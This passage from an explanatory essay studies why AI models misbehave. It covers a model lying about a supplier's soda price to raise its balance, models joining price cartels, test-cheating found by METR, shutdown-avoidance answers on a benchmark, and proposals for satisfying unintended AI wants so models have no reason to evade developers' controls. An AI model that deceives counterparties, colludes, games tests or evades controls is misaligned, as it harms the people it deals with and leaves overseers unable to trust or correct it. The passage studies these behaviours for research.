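The test gives only indirect evidence about the pursuit gap. A model that writes about avoiding shutdown has made no effort to avoid it, so nobody can tell whether it pursues staying on in proportion to how useful that is. The model has nothing to gain or lose in the task, and Alparslan and colleagues caution that an answer containing such reasoning doesn't establish that the model has the corresponding goal.

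### Four explanations of one lie

Opus 5.5 may have invented a soda price for any of several reasons. It may have been imitating buyers who bluff in the human writing it learned from. It may have been following its instructions to maximize its balance. It may have treated the balance as a score, since its training had rewarded it for high scores. Or it may have worked out that the lie would lower its costs. These explanations predict different behaviour in new conditions.

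| Explanation | How to test it | What the model should do if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| It imitates human buyers | Give it an unfamiliar kind of deal in which lying would pay | Lie less often |
| It follows instructions | Tell it that the owner wants honest dealing, even at a loss | Stop lying |
| It wants a high score | Tell it that scoring has ended but the business will go on | Lose interest in the balance |
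| It plans from the goal of making money | Show it that the supplier's prices can't change | Stop lying to that supplier |

More than one explanation can be true. A model may plan because its instructions tell it to, and use tricks it learned from people. But instructions don't explain every choice. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both had the goal of making as much money as possible, yet one kept joining cartels and the other kept refusing. Their training must have left them with different ideas about which means are acceptable, or with different habits.

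Imitation explains some results better than others. Human writing contains many stories about machines that resist being switched off, so imitation could easily account for answers on InstrumentalEval. It is harder to see how imitation alone would lead a model to multiply its own prices by 0.79. The cheating that METR found fits reward-seeking well, but it also fits a model that took "pass the tests" as its instruction, or one that relied on a kludge of tricks that had worked before.

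None of these tests would show whether a model stops pursuing money once more of it has no use. In Vending-Bench, every extra dollar adds to the score, so even a model that pursued money only as a means would have no reason to earn less. Researchers could tell the model that the owner needs $5,000 and will give any surplus back to the customers. This would resemble the experiment with jokes that people had no time to read. A model that kept lying to suppliers after reaching $5,000 would be pursuing more money than the owner needs, either from habit or because money had become a goal in itself.

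If a model turns out to want something its developers didn't intend, such as a high score, and that want is easy to satisfy, the developers might satisfy it so that the model has no reason to get around their controls. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such wants to hunger. Selection made people care a great deal about food, but a well-fed person has little reason to steal it. Giving the model a high score would not work if it always wants a higher one, or if it is a schemer that wants the score only because it leads to power.
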